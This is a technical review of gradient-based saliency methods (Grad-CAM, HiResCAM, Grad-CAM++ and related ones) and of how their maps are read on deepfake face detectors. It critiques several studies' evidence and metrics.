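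The smooth outline of a Grad-CAM blob comes from the enlargement, so its exact shape gives no information about the evidence. The map can also miss small details. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that low resolution is why their 14 × 14 maps failed to highlight thin bicycles. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) adds that averaging the gradients makes Grad-CAM miss small or low-contrast features, and many traces of forgery are small or low-contrast.

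### A 2 × 2 example

The averaging in step 3 can cause a more serious problem than blur. Take a layer with two feature maps of four cells each:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \frac{\partial z}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}, \quad \frac{\partial z}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

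The gradients of the first feature map average 1 and those of the second average −0.5. Grad-CAM therefore computes

$$1\cdot A^1 - 0.5\cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&-1.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and highlights the top-left cell alone. But the gradient for the activation of 4 in that cell is zero, so a small change to it would leave the logit as it is. The weight of 1 came entirely from the other three cells, where the first feature map has no activation. Grad-CAM has combined a strong activation in one place with sensitivity in other places.

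*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposes a replacement that works without averaging the gradients. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds over the feature maps. The top-left cell gets 4 × 0 + 0 × (−1) = 0, and the bottom-right cell gets 0 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −3. Clipping negative values to zero leaves the HiResCAM map blank.

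Which map is right depends on what comes after the layer. If a single fully connected layer follows, the logit is a constant plus the sum of each activation times its weight, and the gradients are those weights. The top-left cell then contributes nothing and the bottom-right cell contributes −3, so HiResCAM's map is right and Grad-CAM's is wrong.

If more layers with ReLUs follow, the top-left activation may have raised the logit even though its gradient is zero, because the logit can rise with an activation and then level off. In that case Grad-CAM would highlight a cell that matters, but only by accident, and HiResCAM would miss it.

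### The case for HiResCAM and its limits

Draelos and Carin prove that for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer shows the terms that add up to the logit. Grad-CAM can only scale a whole feature map or reverse its sign, so it can't show that the same feature counts for "fake" in one place and against it in another.

To see how much this matters, they trained variants of two standard networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, to recognise 20 kinds of object. The average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the object and the network. For HiResCAM the distance was always 0, as the proof implies, because the true contributions in these networks are the HiResCAM map.

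Workers on a crowdsourcing site compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 pairs of an image and a class. For most classes, they judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. When the class was "person", they judged Grad-CAM more focused in 65% of comparisons and HiResCAM in 22%. Grad-CAM also overlapped better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, with an average score of 31.8 against 29.1 on the ResNet variant, where 100 would be a perfect match. Grad-CAM therefore looked better and localised objects better, even though it departed from the network's own arithmetic. On chest scans, however, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

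The argument applies to fewer networks than the paper's title suggests. On networks with the CAM ending, which include the standard ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map, so averaging it changes nothing. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give identical maps at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling step from their ResNet and DenseNet before they could compare the methods. Standard Xception also has the CAM ending, so the objection does not affect an Xception detector's last-layer maps. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16, Draelos and Carin acknowledge that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee.

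Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested that remaining case with their partly disconnected network, which still classified 66.5% of photographs correctly, against 71.5% for an intact version. They made 200 pictures with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the bottom 54 pixels, which could not affect the output. They scored each map by dividing its size in the bottom strip by its total size, both measured as the square root of the sum of squares. The correct score was 0, but Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on spliced photographs and 21.6% on generated pictures. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the part of the image the network could use. HiResCAM scored 0 on both sets.

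They also proved that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image produces activations, even in a region that the classifier cannot use. This proof is weaker evidence than the trained network, because with random weights the sum in step 4 is as likely to be negative as positive, and setting negative sums to zero is enough to make the average positive.

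Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM produced maps that were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image had no influence on the output. The disconnected cells contributed nothing, but many pixels in their squares affected the output through neighbouring cells, and HiResCAM could never highlight those pixels. HiResCAM assigns the right values to cells but, like Grad-CAM, makes the error of painting each cell's value over its own square.

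### Layer, target and clipping

The user has to choose a layer and an output. Selvaraju and colleagues usually got the best-looking maps from the deepest convolutional layer and found that localisation worsened as layers got shallower. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from neighbouring layers differed little except where the grid changed size. They based their preference for the deepest layer on photographs of objects, but a detector may pick up blending or compression traces in earlier layers with finer grids. Grad-CAM is harder to justify in those layers because a single weight has to represent more gradients, for example 784 in a 28 × 28 feature map, and these may differ widely.

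LayerCAM avoids this by keeping a separate weight for each cell. According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), it is HiResCAM with negative gradients set to zero before the multiplication. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues say it makes fine detail from shallower layers usable. They reviewed 57 papers and found that most methods in the family compute a weighted sum of feature maps, but differ in how they compute the weights, where they take the feature maps from and how they evaluate the result.

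The choice of output matters because Grad-CAM produces a map even for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about $10^{-20}$, yet the map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They present this as robustness to the attack, but it also means that a clear map for a class is not evidence that the network predicted that class.

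In a detector with one logit, changing the target from "fake" to "real" reverses the sign of every gradient, every weight and every cell of the sum. If $S$ is the sum before clipping, the two maps are

$$L_{\text{fake}} = \max(S, 0), \qquad L_{\text{real}} = \max(-S, 0)$$

The "real" map shows exactly what clipping removed from the "fake" map, so no cell can be bright in both. In the 2 × 2 example, the "fake" map has 4 in the top left and the "real" map has 1.5 in the bottom right. Selvaraju and colleagues use the same reversal to find regions that would make a network change its prediction.

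A developer who draws the "fake" map for a photograph that the detector calls real will therefore see the evidence against the verdict. The developer may not notice, because the detector has only one output, and software that explains the highest-scoring output by default will always explain that one. Even for a fake, the map doesn't show how strong the opposing evidence was. If the bottom-right cell were −40 instead of −1.5, the displayed map would look the same.

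With two logits, the "fake" and "real" maps have separate weights and can both be bright over the mouth. Computing the map from the "fake" logit minus the "real" logit restores the contrast, as it does with pixel gradients. In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) found programs named Grad-CAM that start from the probability after softmax, although Selvaraju and colleagues specify the score before it. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is proportional to the gradient of the difference between the logits, so after rescaling, these programs implicitly draw the map of the difference instead of the map of one logit.

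Selvaraju and colleagues justify the clipping by its effect on localisation. They drew a box around the largest bright region of each map and checked it against the labelled object. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. They explain that negative cells usually belong to other objects in the picture. Part of the difference may also come from how the map is displayed. If software rescales values from −1.5 to 4 to run from 0 to 1, a cell with the value 0 ends up at 0.27 and looks mildly important. Hiding negative cells makes sense when the task is to find a dog, but in a fake-face detector they are the evidence that the face is real, and a developer needs them to understand how the detector reached its score. A map with one colour for positive values and another for negative ones would show both.

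### Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++

Guided Grad-CAM is meant to restore the fine detail that a coarse grid loses. It multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation sends the gradient back to the pixels, but at each ReLU it passes the gradient on only where both the gradient and the activation are positive. The product keeps the location from Grad-CAM and the texture from guided backpropagation, so the map for a tiger cat shows its stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM in their human studies.

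The fine detail in a Guided Grad-CAM map is less trustworthy than the location. Guided backpropagation alone gives nearly identical pictures for the cat and the dog in the same photograph, and Draelos and Carin cite work showing that it partly reconstructs the input image. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with how much the score changed when they covered patches of the image. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for the two combined. Crisp eyelashes in a Guided Grad-CAM map of a face may just be the eyelashes in the photograph, visible because the coarse map was bright around the eye.

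Grad-CAM++ changes the weights instead, with the aim of covering several instances of the same object. It discards negative gradients and replaces the plain average with a weighted sum:

$$a_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^k_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big), \qquad \alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\sum_{m,n}A^k_{mn}}$$

The second formula is Lerma and Lucas's simplification of the one in common software. They found that the product in its denominator is usually small compared with 2, which makes nearly all the coefficients about one half. On one photograph, most lay between 0.48 and 0.53. When the product is close to −2, the coefficient becomes huge in magnitude, and across 10,000 images the extremes were about −1.4 million and 560,000. Apart from these cases, Grad-CAM++ is practically the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed.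 *Grad-CAM++* (2017) reports poor results when the method keeps negative gradients.

Lerma and Lucas also found programs that drop negative gradients but are still called Grad-CAM. In a detector, this destroys the contrast between "fake" and "real". Suppose one feature map's gradients for "fake" are 3, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is 0, so the feature map has no weight in ordinary Grad-CAM. With only positive gradients, its weight is 0.75 for "fake" and, once the signs are reversed, also 0.75 for "real", so the same region appears as evidence for both. Activations after a ReLU are never negative either, so no terms in the sum cancel and the final clipping has no effect.

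### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

All these versions assume that the network produces feature maps. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a token, a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each token with a weighted mix of the others. The common model ViT-B/16 turns a 224 × 224 image into 196 patch tokens, which can be arranged in a 14 × 14 grid. It also adds a class token, from which it computes its answer.

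In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (August 2026), Wall, Wang and colleagues audited how researchers adapt Grad-CAM to vision transformers. From about 550 candidate papers in major computer vision and machine learning venues, they identified 175 that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer, and recorded what each cited for the method.

| Basis given for the Grad-CAM maps | Papers |
|---|---|
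| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification, or earlier work on transformers that the paper says it follows | 26 |
| Earlier work on transformers, without saying whether the paper follows it | 18 |
| Only a software repository | 17 |
| No source | 13 |

The 26 papers in the second row contain 13 distinct adaptations, which fall into two broad groups. Some treat each position in a token's list of numbers as a channel, so that its values across the patches form a feature map, and then apply the usual formula. This estimates how features at each patch contribute to the score. Others multiply attention weights, for example those between the class token and each patch, by their gradients. This concerns how strongly the class token draws on each patch, and often involves no weighted sum of feature maps.

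Each approach involves further choices. Wall and colleagues describe six places in a layer from which to take the values, and two ways to weight them, by the gradients of the patch tokens or by the gradient of the class token. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, so these choices alone give 144 possible maps for one image and one class. When they drew these maps for a photograph of a terrier, some concentrated on the dog, some highlighted its surroundings and some looked almost inverted. One photograph is not enough to establish how often this happens, and they do not claim that any version is the most faithful. But an author could try several versions, publish the most convincing one and still accurately call it Grad-CAM.

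Some of the differences are unrelated to the evidence in the image. After the last attention step, only the class token affects the answer, so the gradients of all the patch tokens are zero, and a map weighted by them is blank even if the model relied heavily on the image. In deeper layers, a token's position is also a less reliable guide to where its information came from, because attention can move information between any two patches in a single step. The token at the mouth may carry information from the hairline or the background. If a paper reports that a transformer detector of fake faces attends to the mouth, readers can't tell what the bright region measures without knowing at least which layer was used, which values were taken from it and how they were weighted.

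## What the maps show on detectors of fake faces

Most published maps for fake-face detectors are bright over the eyes, nose or mouth. This finding predates current generators and is often based on only a few images.

Ding, Raziei and colleagues (2019), in *Swapped Face Detection using Deep Learning and Subjective Assessment*, trained a ResNet-18 network on 420,053 real and swapped pictures of celebrities. It classified 97.19% of pictures correctly for one swapping method and 99.88% for the other. In a few example maps, Grad-CAM highlighted the nose and eyes but not the background. Ding and colleagues suggested that these features usually have the most visible artefacts. But the maps showed the same pattern for real faces, which have no artefacts. Each map was drawn for the higher of two logits, so the nose and eyes of a real face appear as evidence for "real". The network may respond to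 the absence of flaws in those features, or equally to something else in the middle of every face. Ding and colleagues also suspected that the network relies on a slight blur in one method's swaps, and blur would affect the whole swapped face.

### Recent studies and the number of images behind them

Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, compared several networks on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of 1,950 real and fake images from social media. They report that ResNet-50 frequently focused on the nose and mouth, while ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, focused on the eyes and the bridge of the nose. They show maps for six of the 789 test images, chosen to illustrate the patterns they saw most often. They cite three of the six as examples of the difference between the networks, but don't count how often it occurred.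 The two networks classified 79% and 81% of the test images correctly, so their accuracy was about the same even though their maps differed. The figure marks important regions in blue, which most heatmaps use for the least important ones, so it is easy to misread.

*Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (Korchi and Waga, October 2026) compares two networks trained to separate real portraits from faces wholly generated by StyleGAN. MobileNetV2, which started from weights learned on everyday photographs, classified 95.90% of validation images correctly, and a small network trained from scratch classified 84.15% correctly. The comparison of their maps rests on one example image. The MobileNetV2 map covered much of the upper face, while the small network's map was sharper and lay near the eyes.

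Grid size may account for part of that difference. MobileNetV2 reduces a 224 × 224 image to 7 × 7 cells, while the small network reduces it only to 28 × 28 because it has just three pooling steps before its last convolution. One MobileNetV2 cell covers as much of the face as 16 cells of the small network, so its map would look broader even if both networks relied on the same pixels. Korchi and Waga warn against treating the bright region as a verified marker of manipulation.

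Kirui, Cho and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from similar pictures. In *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection*, they raise the concern that a detector might rely on compression or other shortcuts, and use Grad-CAM and LIME to check their own. The maps highlight the eyes, nose, mouth and face boundary, which they take as support for the detector. They discuss four pairs of real and fake images.

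Their detector has one branch for the image and another for its frequency spectrum. They computed Grad-CAM only on the image branch, so it could not have revealed a shortcut in the frequency branch. LIME covers both branches because it alters the image and records the final output. However, the pixels of the eyes and mouth also carry compression traces, so a bright mouth in either map doesn't rule out that the detector relies on those traces.

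### Maps that change with the generator

In *TalkingHeadBench*, Xiong, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that a detector's Grad-CAM maps sometimes highlighted areas outside the face. Their benchmark contains 2,994 fake videos of people talking. Their best detector was TALL, a transformer that reads several video frames laid out as one image. They drew 18 maps for it, using one confidently detected fake from each of six generators under each of three ways of dividing the data into training and test sets. Most maps were bright over the eyes, nose and mouth. But when TALL had trained on all six generators, its maps for Hallo2 and EMOPortraits were bright in the background instead. When it had not trained on EMOPortraits, its map for that generator was bright on the neck.

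These places make some sense, because EMOPortraits often moves the head without the neck, so the head seems to float, and Hallo2 can leave hair frozen while the head turns. But the backgrounds also differ because the fake videos start from still portraits in a photo collection, whereas the real ones come from two video collections. A detector could therefore learn to tell the collections apart by their backgrounds.

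When a map shows a bright background, Xiong and colleagues describe it as flexible use of the generator's traces if the detector caught the fake, and as reliance on irrelevant cues if it misclassified the video. TALL confidently detected 188 EMOPortraits fakes after training on that generator, but it missed 72 of them when neither the generator nor the people had appeared in training. A map with the same bright background could belong to either group, so a developer who didn't already know the right answer could not use it to tell a good reason from a bad one.

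In an earlier study, *Cross-Dataset Deepfake Detection*, Brodarič, Štruc and Peer (2024) trained Xception detectors, each on one of seven kinds of fake made from the FaceForensics++ videos. The detectors' AUC was between 0.93 and 0.997 on the kind of fake they were trained on but fell as low as 0.505 on others. Their Grad-CAM maps mostly covered small areas where artefacts could be expected from the generator that made their training fakes.

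Brodarič and colleagues compared three types of detector and found that those with broad maps performed better on unfamiliar fakes. Xiong and colleagues found the opposite pattern in two detectors. DeepFake-Adapter had more diffuse maps than TALL and performed less consistently on fakes from new generators. These comparisons cover too few detectors to justify judging a detector by how widely its map spreads.

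### Turning "attends to the mouth" into a number

A claim about the mouth becomes measurable once the researcher fixes where the mouth is. A landmark detector marks points such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the lips. The researcher takes the outermost points, adds a margin and draws a rectangle. The relevance mass of that box $R$ is its share of the map's total positive value:

$$M_R = \frac{\sum_{i\in R}\max(L_i,0)}{\sum_i \max(L_i,0)}$$

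where $L_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. This share means little without the size of the box. If the box covers a fraction $a_R$ of the image, a map with the same value everywhere puts exactly $a_R$ of its mass there. Dividing $M_R$ by $a_R$ gives the concentration, which is 1 for a uniform map.

Suppose a mouth box measures 80 × 46 pixels in a 224 × 224 crop, or 7.3% of the image. If 22% of the map's mass falls inside the box, the concentration is 3.0, meaning that the average pixel value in the box is three times the average over the whole image. The highest possible concentration is $1/a_R$, which is 13.6 for this box but only 2.2 for a box that covers 45% of the image, so concentrations for large and small boxes are not directly comparable.

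### A detector's map on a robot's mouth

In *RoboFake* (October 2026), Chen and Xu tested detectors trained on FaceForensics++ with video of a humanoid robot whose lips move in time with speech. The footage shows a real object, so it contains no digitally forged face. They also used synthesised video of the same robot speaking the same sentences. For five convolutional detectors, they computed Grad-CAM maps on 128 frames per group and measured the map mass inside two fixed boxes, a face box covering 45% of the image and a mouth box covering 10%.

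One of the detectors, SBI, learns from real faces and from "self-blended" images, which blend a face with a slightly altered copy of itself. The mouth box covered 10% of the image. It held 21% of the mass of SBI's maps on the Deepfakes subset of FaceForensics++, a concentration of 2.1, and 71% on the physical robot, a concentration of 7.1. On the robot, an average pixel in the mouth box had about 22 times the value of an average pixel outside it.

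The area baseline corrects for the size of the mouth box but not for its position in the face. On Deepfakes, SBI's maps had 91% of their mass in the face box. If the mouth box lies wholly inside the face box, it takes up 22% of the face box's area and holds 23% of its mass, about what its area would predict. The concentration of 2.1 therefore arises almost entirely because the map covers the face. On the robot, the mouth box holds 81% of the mass in the face box, which the position of the face does not explain.

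The 71% mouth share does not by itself show that SBI treated the robot's mouth as evidence of a fake and labelled the video fake. Chen and Xu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the real frames in FaceForensics++. The table compares the mouth shares with the detectors' decisions at these thresholds.

| Detector | Mouth share, Deepfakes | Mouth share, physical robot | Mouth share, synthesised robot | Physical robot frames labelled fake |
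|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 46.7% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 6.4% |
| F3Net | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 96.7% |
| SRM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 99.5% |
| SBI | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 4.4% |

SBI had by far the most mouth-centred maps and labelled the fewest robot frames fake. It flagged 6.7% of real human videos that had gone through the same processing, a slightly larger share than of robot frames. F3Net and SRM labelled nearly every robot frame fake, and their mouth shares were close to those on Deepfakes.

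SBI still scored the robot higher than people, with an AUC of 0.88, but most of the robot's scores were below the threshold. At a much lower threshold, where SBI misses fakes as often as it flags real frames, it labelled 98.2% of robot frames and 24.4% of the processed human frames as fake. The maps are the same at both thresholds because Grad-CAM explains the score and doesn't use the threshold.

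The 128 frames also have limited variety, because the recordings show one robot speaking three sentences with its head turned about 30° from the camera. Most faces in FaceForensics++ are close to frontal. The boxes were fixed in the crop rather than fitted to landmarks, so the mouth box may cover slightly different parts of a turned robot head and a frontal human face. That alone probably doesn't explain a shift from 21% to 71%. In a separate ten-second recording of the robot, SBI labelled 99.1% of frames fake at the strict threshold, so its output depended heavily on the recording.

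### SmoothGrad maps and a known edit

Even a landmark box does not show where a forgery was made. In *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022) created fakes in which they knew which part was forged. They copied only the eyes, nose or mouth from a fake video into the matching real one, then measured how much of the SmoothGrad map fell inside the copied part. They did this for 230 fakes made from 100 real videos in one dataset and 107 fakes made from 37 real videos in another. For SmoothGrad, they used 25 noisy copies per video, with noise of 15% of the colour range.

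They also used three scores to describe how the maps look on whole fakes. The first, total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels and frames differ, so it is low for a smooth map. The second measures how widely the mass spreads around its centre. The third, the Gini index, rises when a few pixels hold most of the mass. The table gives averages over three training runs on the first dataset, the DeepFake Detection Challenge. S3D is a convolutional network for video, and MViT is a video transformer.

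| Detector | AUC on whole fakes | Total variation | Spread | Mass inside the edited part | Top 100 pixels inside the edited part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3D, trained on filtered video | 0.54 | 0.428 | 1,373 | 12.2% | 13.5% |
| S3D, standard | 0.89 | 0.285 | 814 | 17.4% | 29.4% |
| S3D, trained with a smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.256 | 726 | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| MViT | 0.96 | 0.246 | 808 | 22.1% | 36.0% |

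The best detector, MViT, also had the smoothest maps and the most mass inside the edited part. Baldassarre and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned the manipulation artefacts better. But smoother maps don't always come from a better detector. With the smoothness penalty, the maps were smoother and more compact, but detection was slightly worse.

The version of S3D in the first row hardly learned to detect fakes, so Baldassarre and colleagues left it out of their main comparison of maps. Its maps had 12.2% of their mass inside the edited part, against 17.4% for the standard version. A detector that does little better than guess can therefore get more than two thirds of the standard score. The two versions differ more in their top 100 pixels, at 13.5% against 29.4%, although results for the failed version varied a lot between runs.

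The AUC in the table comes from complete fakes. A detector that recognises a fully swapped face might call a face with only a swapped nose real, and its map would then explain a verdict that missed the edit. The edited part may also be the wrong target for the map, because a detector could compare a swapped mouth with untouched eyes and rely on the mismatch. Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that someone who asks why a video is fake expects to see the altered part. That is a reasonable aim for a display, but the score then measures how well the map locates the edit, which may not be all the detector relied on.

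Thirty-four people also rated four ways of displaying the maps. They gave the highest ratings to a version that adds up the map over each part of the face and highlights whole parts. This version shows even scattered pixels as a highlighted part, such as the eyes or mouth, so it hides the difference between a small artefact in one corner of the lips and weak values all over them.

### Four explanations of a face-centred map

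A map centred on facial features could arise in at least four ways:

1. The traces of forgery lie in those features.
2. Developers crop images so that the face fills the centre.
3. The eyes, nostrils and lips have strong edges, and the map follows edges.
4. The detector reads identity, expression or the general look of the face, which people also recognise from these features.

Cropping explains much of the mass inside the face but not every difference within it. SBI's mouth share more than tripled on the robot, although the face was near the centre of the crop in both groups. The contrast between ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt also suggests that cropping is not the whole explanation, since both networks received the same pictures, but there were very few of them. Chen and Xu also greyed out parts of the image, and their results show that the face drove the response in this comparison. With only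 the face visible, all six detectors they tested still gave the robot higher scores than people, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.95, whereas no AUC exceeded 0.61 with only the background visible.

The background mattered more in the comparison of the physical robot with its synthesised copy. Xception's maps had 93% of their mass in the face box for both, yet with the face greyed out it still separated the two with an AUC of 0.98. The synthesised video had its own rendering of the background. The AUC doesn't prove that Xception used the background when the face was visible, since a grey patch is unlike anything in its training data. Still, a map with 93% of its mass on the face doesn't rule out a strong cue elsewhere.

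Edges are harder to exclude. The robot's lips may have sharper outlines than human lips, which could raise SBI's mouth share without any trace of forgery. The maps of Brodarič and colleagues offer some evidence against edges as the only cause. Their maps shifted with the generator used in training, even though the Xception detectors had the same architecture and learned from fakes of the same videos. Maps that only followed the edges of the face should not have shifted. To measure how much edges contribute, a researcher would need to compare each map with an edge drawing of the same face.

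The network tested by Ding and colleagues may well rely on identity, because their dataset contains only 86 celebrities, with about 1,000 original pictures each. A network could learn which face belongs with which hair and detect when a swap breaks the pairing. In TalkingHeadBench, the people in the test videos did not appear in training, so TALL could not succeed by recognising them, though it could still use expressions or lip movements. Chen and Xu provide more direct evidence that some detectors respond to how a face looks. With only the face visible, EfficientNet-B4, F3Net and SRM gave the physical robot higher "fake" scores than the synthesised one. A detector of synthesis should do the opposite, and Chen and Xu conclude that these scores seem to measure how un-human the face looks.

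SRM's maps had 71% of their mass on the face and 21% on the mouth for Deepfakes, and 70% and 20% for the physical robot. Only the Deepfakes contain a digitally altered face, so a map that is nearly identical by these measures can appear without forgery traces. Such traces are still a plausible explanation for many maps, particularly where the bright area matches a known fault of the generator.

The partial swaps come closest to a test that separates forgery traces from the other three explanations, but the average score does not use them fully. A detector whose map was the same for every version of a face, with 52% of its mass on the eyes, nose and mouth together, would average one third of 52%, or about 17.3%, over Baldassarre and colleagues' three swaps. The standard S3D scored almost the same, 17.4%. It would be more informative to compare the mouth's share of the map when only the mouth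 is fake with its share when only the eyes are fake. Cropping, edges and identity stay almost the same between those two versions, so a much larger share when the mouth is fake would point to the forgery itself.

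## Why maps differ from image to image and what that implies

The bright areas can move from face to face even when the same detector and method produce all the maps. For *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) collected 1,869 face-swap videos from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili and tried seven detectors. CapsuleForensics, trained on FaceForensics++, did best. It caught 86% of the fakes, and 69% of the videos it flagged were fake. To find out what it relied on, they computed maps with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline image and the input image. The maps varied so much that the team labelled them by hand and counted the labels.

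### Hand labels for one detector's maps

From each video, Pu and colleagues took the face with the detector's most confident classification and kept the top 10% of pixels in that face's map. They sorted the faces into four outcomes: fakes called fake, fakes called real, real faces called real and real faces called fake. In a pilot with 30 faces per outcome, three members of the team independently labeled what each map highlighted: eyes, nose, mouth, face boundary, background or no discernible features. A map could have several labels, and a label counted if at least two people chose it.

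The numbers of eye, nose and mouth labels did not distinguish the outcomes, so the team used only the other three labels. They then drew 100 faces at random for each outcome.

| Label | Comparison | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Faces called fake against faces called real | 0.216 | 2.89 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| No discernible features | Faces called fake against faces called real | 2.579 | 0.031 |
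| Face boundary | Real faces called real against the other three outcomes | 2.627 | 0.002 |

The odds of a label are the number of maps that have it divided by the number that don't. The odds of a highlighted background were about a fifth as high among faces classified as fake as among faces classified as real. Both this label and "no discernible features" were linked to the verdict itself, not to whether it was right, so a developer could not use either label to spot mistakes.

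Pu and colleagues also infer that if someone added suitable background features around a fake face, CapsuleForensics would be about 4.6 times as likely to call it real. They get this figure by dividing 1 by the odds ratio, 0.216, but an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. Suppose 120 of the 200 faces called real had a highlighted background. The odds ratio would then imply that about 49 of the 200 faces called fake had one too. Of the 169 faces with a highlighted background, 71% would have been called real, compared with 35% of the other 231. That makes them about twice as likely to be called real, not 4.6 times. These percentages also depend on the team's decision to sample equal numbers of faces called real and called fake.

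A larger problem is that nobody changed the backgrounds. The labels describe maps of images that the detector had already classified, so something else may explain both the label and the classification. For example, some videos might give looser crops, with more background to highlight, and also have a sharpness or compression that the detector associates with real faces. The software may also have computed maps for the "real" output in one group and the "fake" output in the other. To test the effect of the background, a researcher would have to put new backgrounds behind the same faces and record how the detector classifies them.

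The dropped labels can be misread in a similar way. Pu and colleagues treat the eyes, nose and mouth as irrelevant to the decision because these labels did not differ between outcomes, but a detector that classified every face by its mouth could also make the mouth bright equally often in all four outcomes. The pilot was also small enough that it could easily have missed a real difference. If a label applied to 15 of 30 faces in one outcome and 21 of 30 in another, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.19.

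### Maps from thirty detectors

In *How Generalizable are Deepfake Image Detectors?*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared detectors built on five convolutional architectures. They trained each architecture once on face swaps from the Celeb-DF dataset and once on Face2Face reenactments. They then made two further versions of each detector by adding some FaceSwap and NeuralTextures images to its training, updating only the last few layers in one version and all layers in the other. This gave 30 detectors in ten groups of three.

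Li and colleagues computed Guided Grad-CAM maps at the last convolutional layer. In their examples, the bright areas were scattered over foreheads, eyes, mouths and backgrounds. They had expected a good detector to use certain fixed regions of the face, and they concluded that these detectors had not found features that reliably separate real faces from fake ones.

To measure the disagreement, they ran each group of siblings on 1,000 fakes per dataset and compared their maps for each fake using structural similarity, a score that combines brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical pictures. They counted scores below 0.7 as dissimilar and scores above 0.9 as highly similar. Most scores were below 0.7 and very few were above 0.9. The siblings agreed somewhat better on the kind of fakes they were trained on. For one group trained on Face2Face, 66.7% of the scores on Face2Face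 fakes fell between 0.7 and 0.9.

These scores compare detectors on one image, so they don't measure how much a single detector's maps change between images. It is also unclear whether sibling detectors' maps should agree. The Xception detector trained only on Celeb-DF classified 54.60% of FaceSwap test images correctly, while the sibling with all layers retrained classified 80.75%. Detectors that differ this much have learned different things, so identical maps would be suspicious. Many of the 30 detectors were also close to guessing on unfamiliar fakes, and *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) found that Grad-CAM maps are less faithful when a detector cannot recognise the fakes.

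The 0.7 threshold is also hard to interpret. If two maps have the same pattern but one is twice as bright, the brightness and contrast terms are each 0.8, and the structural similarity is 0.64. That is below the threshold, so the maps count as dissimilar even though they rank every pixel identically. Comparing copies of one detector trained on the same data from different random starts would have shown what score to expect from detectors that learned much the same thing.

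### What can make two maps differ

Some of the variation is desirable, because different forgeries leave traces in different places. In *Curvelet-Based Frequency-Aware Feature Enhancement for Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector's Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted the lips and lower face for NeuralTextures fakes and several parts of the face for most other methods. A detector that used fixed regions for both kinds of fake, as Li and colleagues wanted, might miss the best evidence in one of them.

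Maps also vary with the person in the picture. Sun, Teoh and Guerzhoy (2020), in *Salient Facial Features from Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to recognise 17 actors and computed guided backpropagation maps for 15 test photographs of each. The actor's identity accounted for 92% of the variation between the maps. Sun and colleagues note that photographs of one person look alike, which must explain part of this. Each map also explained the score for the correct actor, so the score being explained changed from actor to actor. The 92% therefore combines differences in appearance, in the features the network used and in the score being explained.

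A detector's maps can also differ from image to image because the output or layer changes, for example when software draws maps for the "fake" output on some faces and the "real" output on others. A developer can remove both causes by choosing one output and one layer before drawing any maps and using them for every image.

Gradient noise is harder to remove. Neighbouring images can have quite different gradients, as with the rippled function in the SmoothGrad example, so two nearly identical video frames may give different pixel maps.

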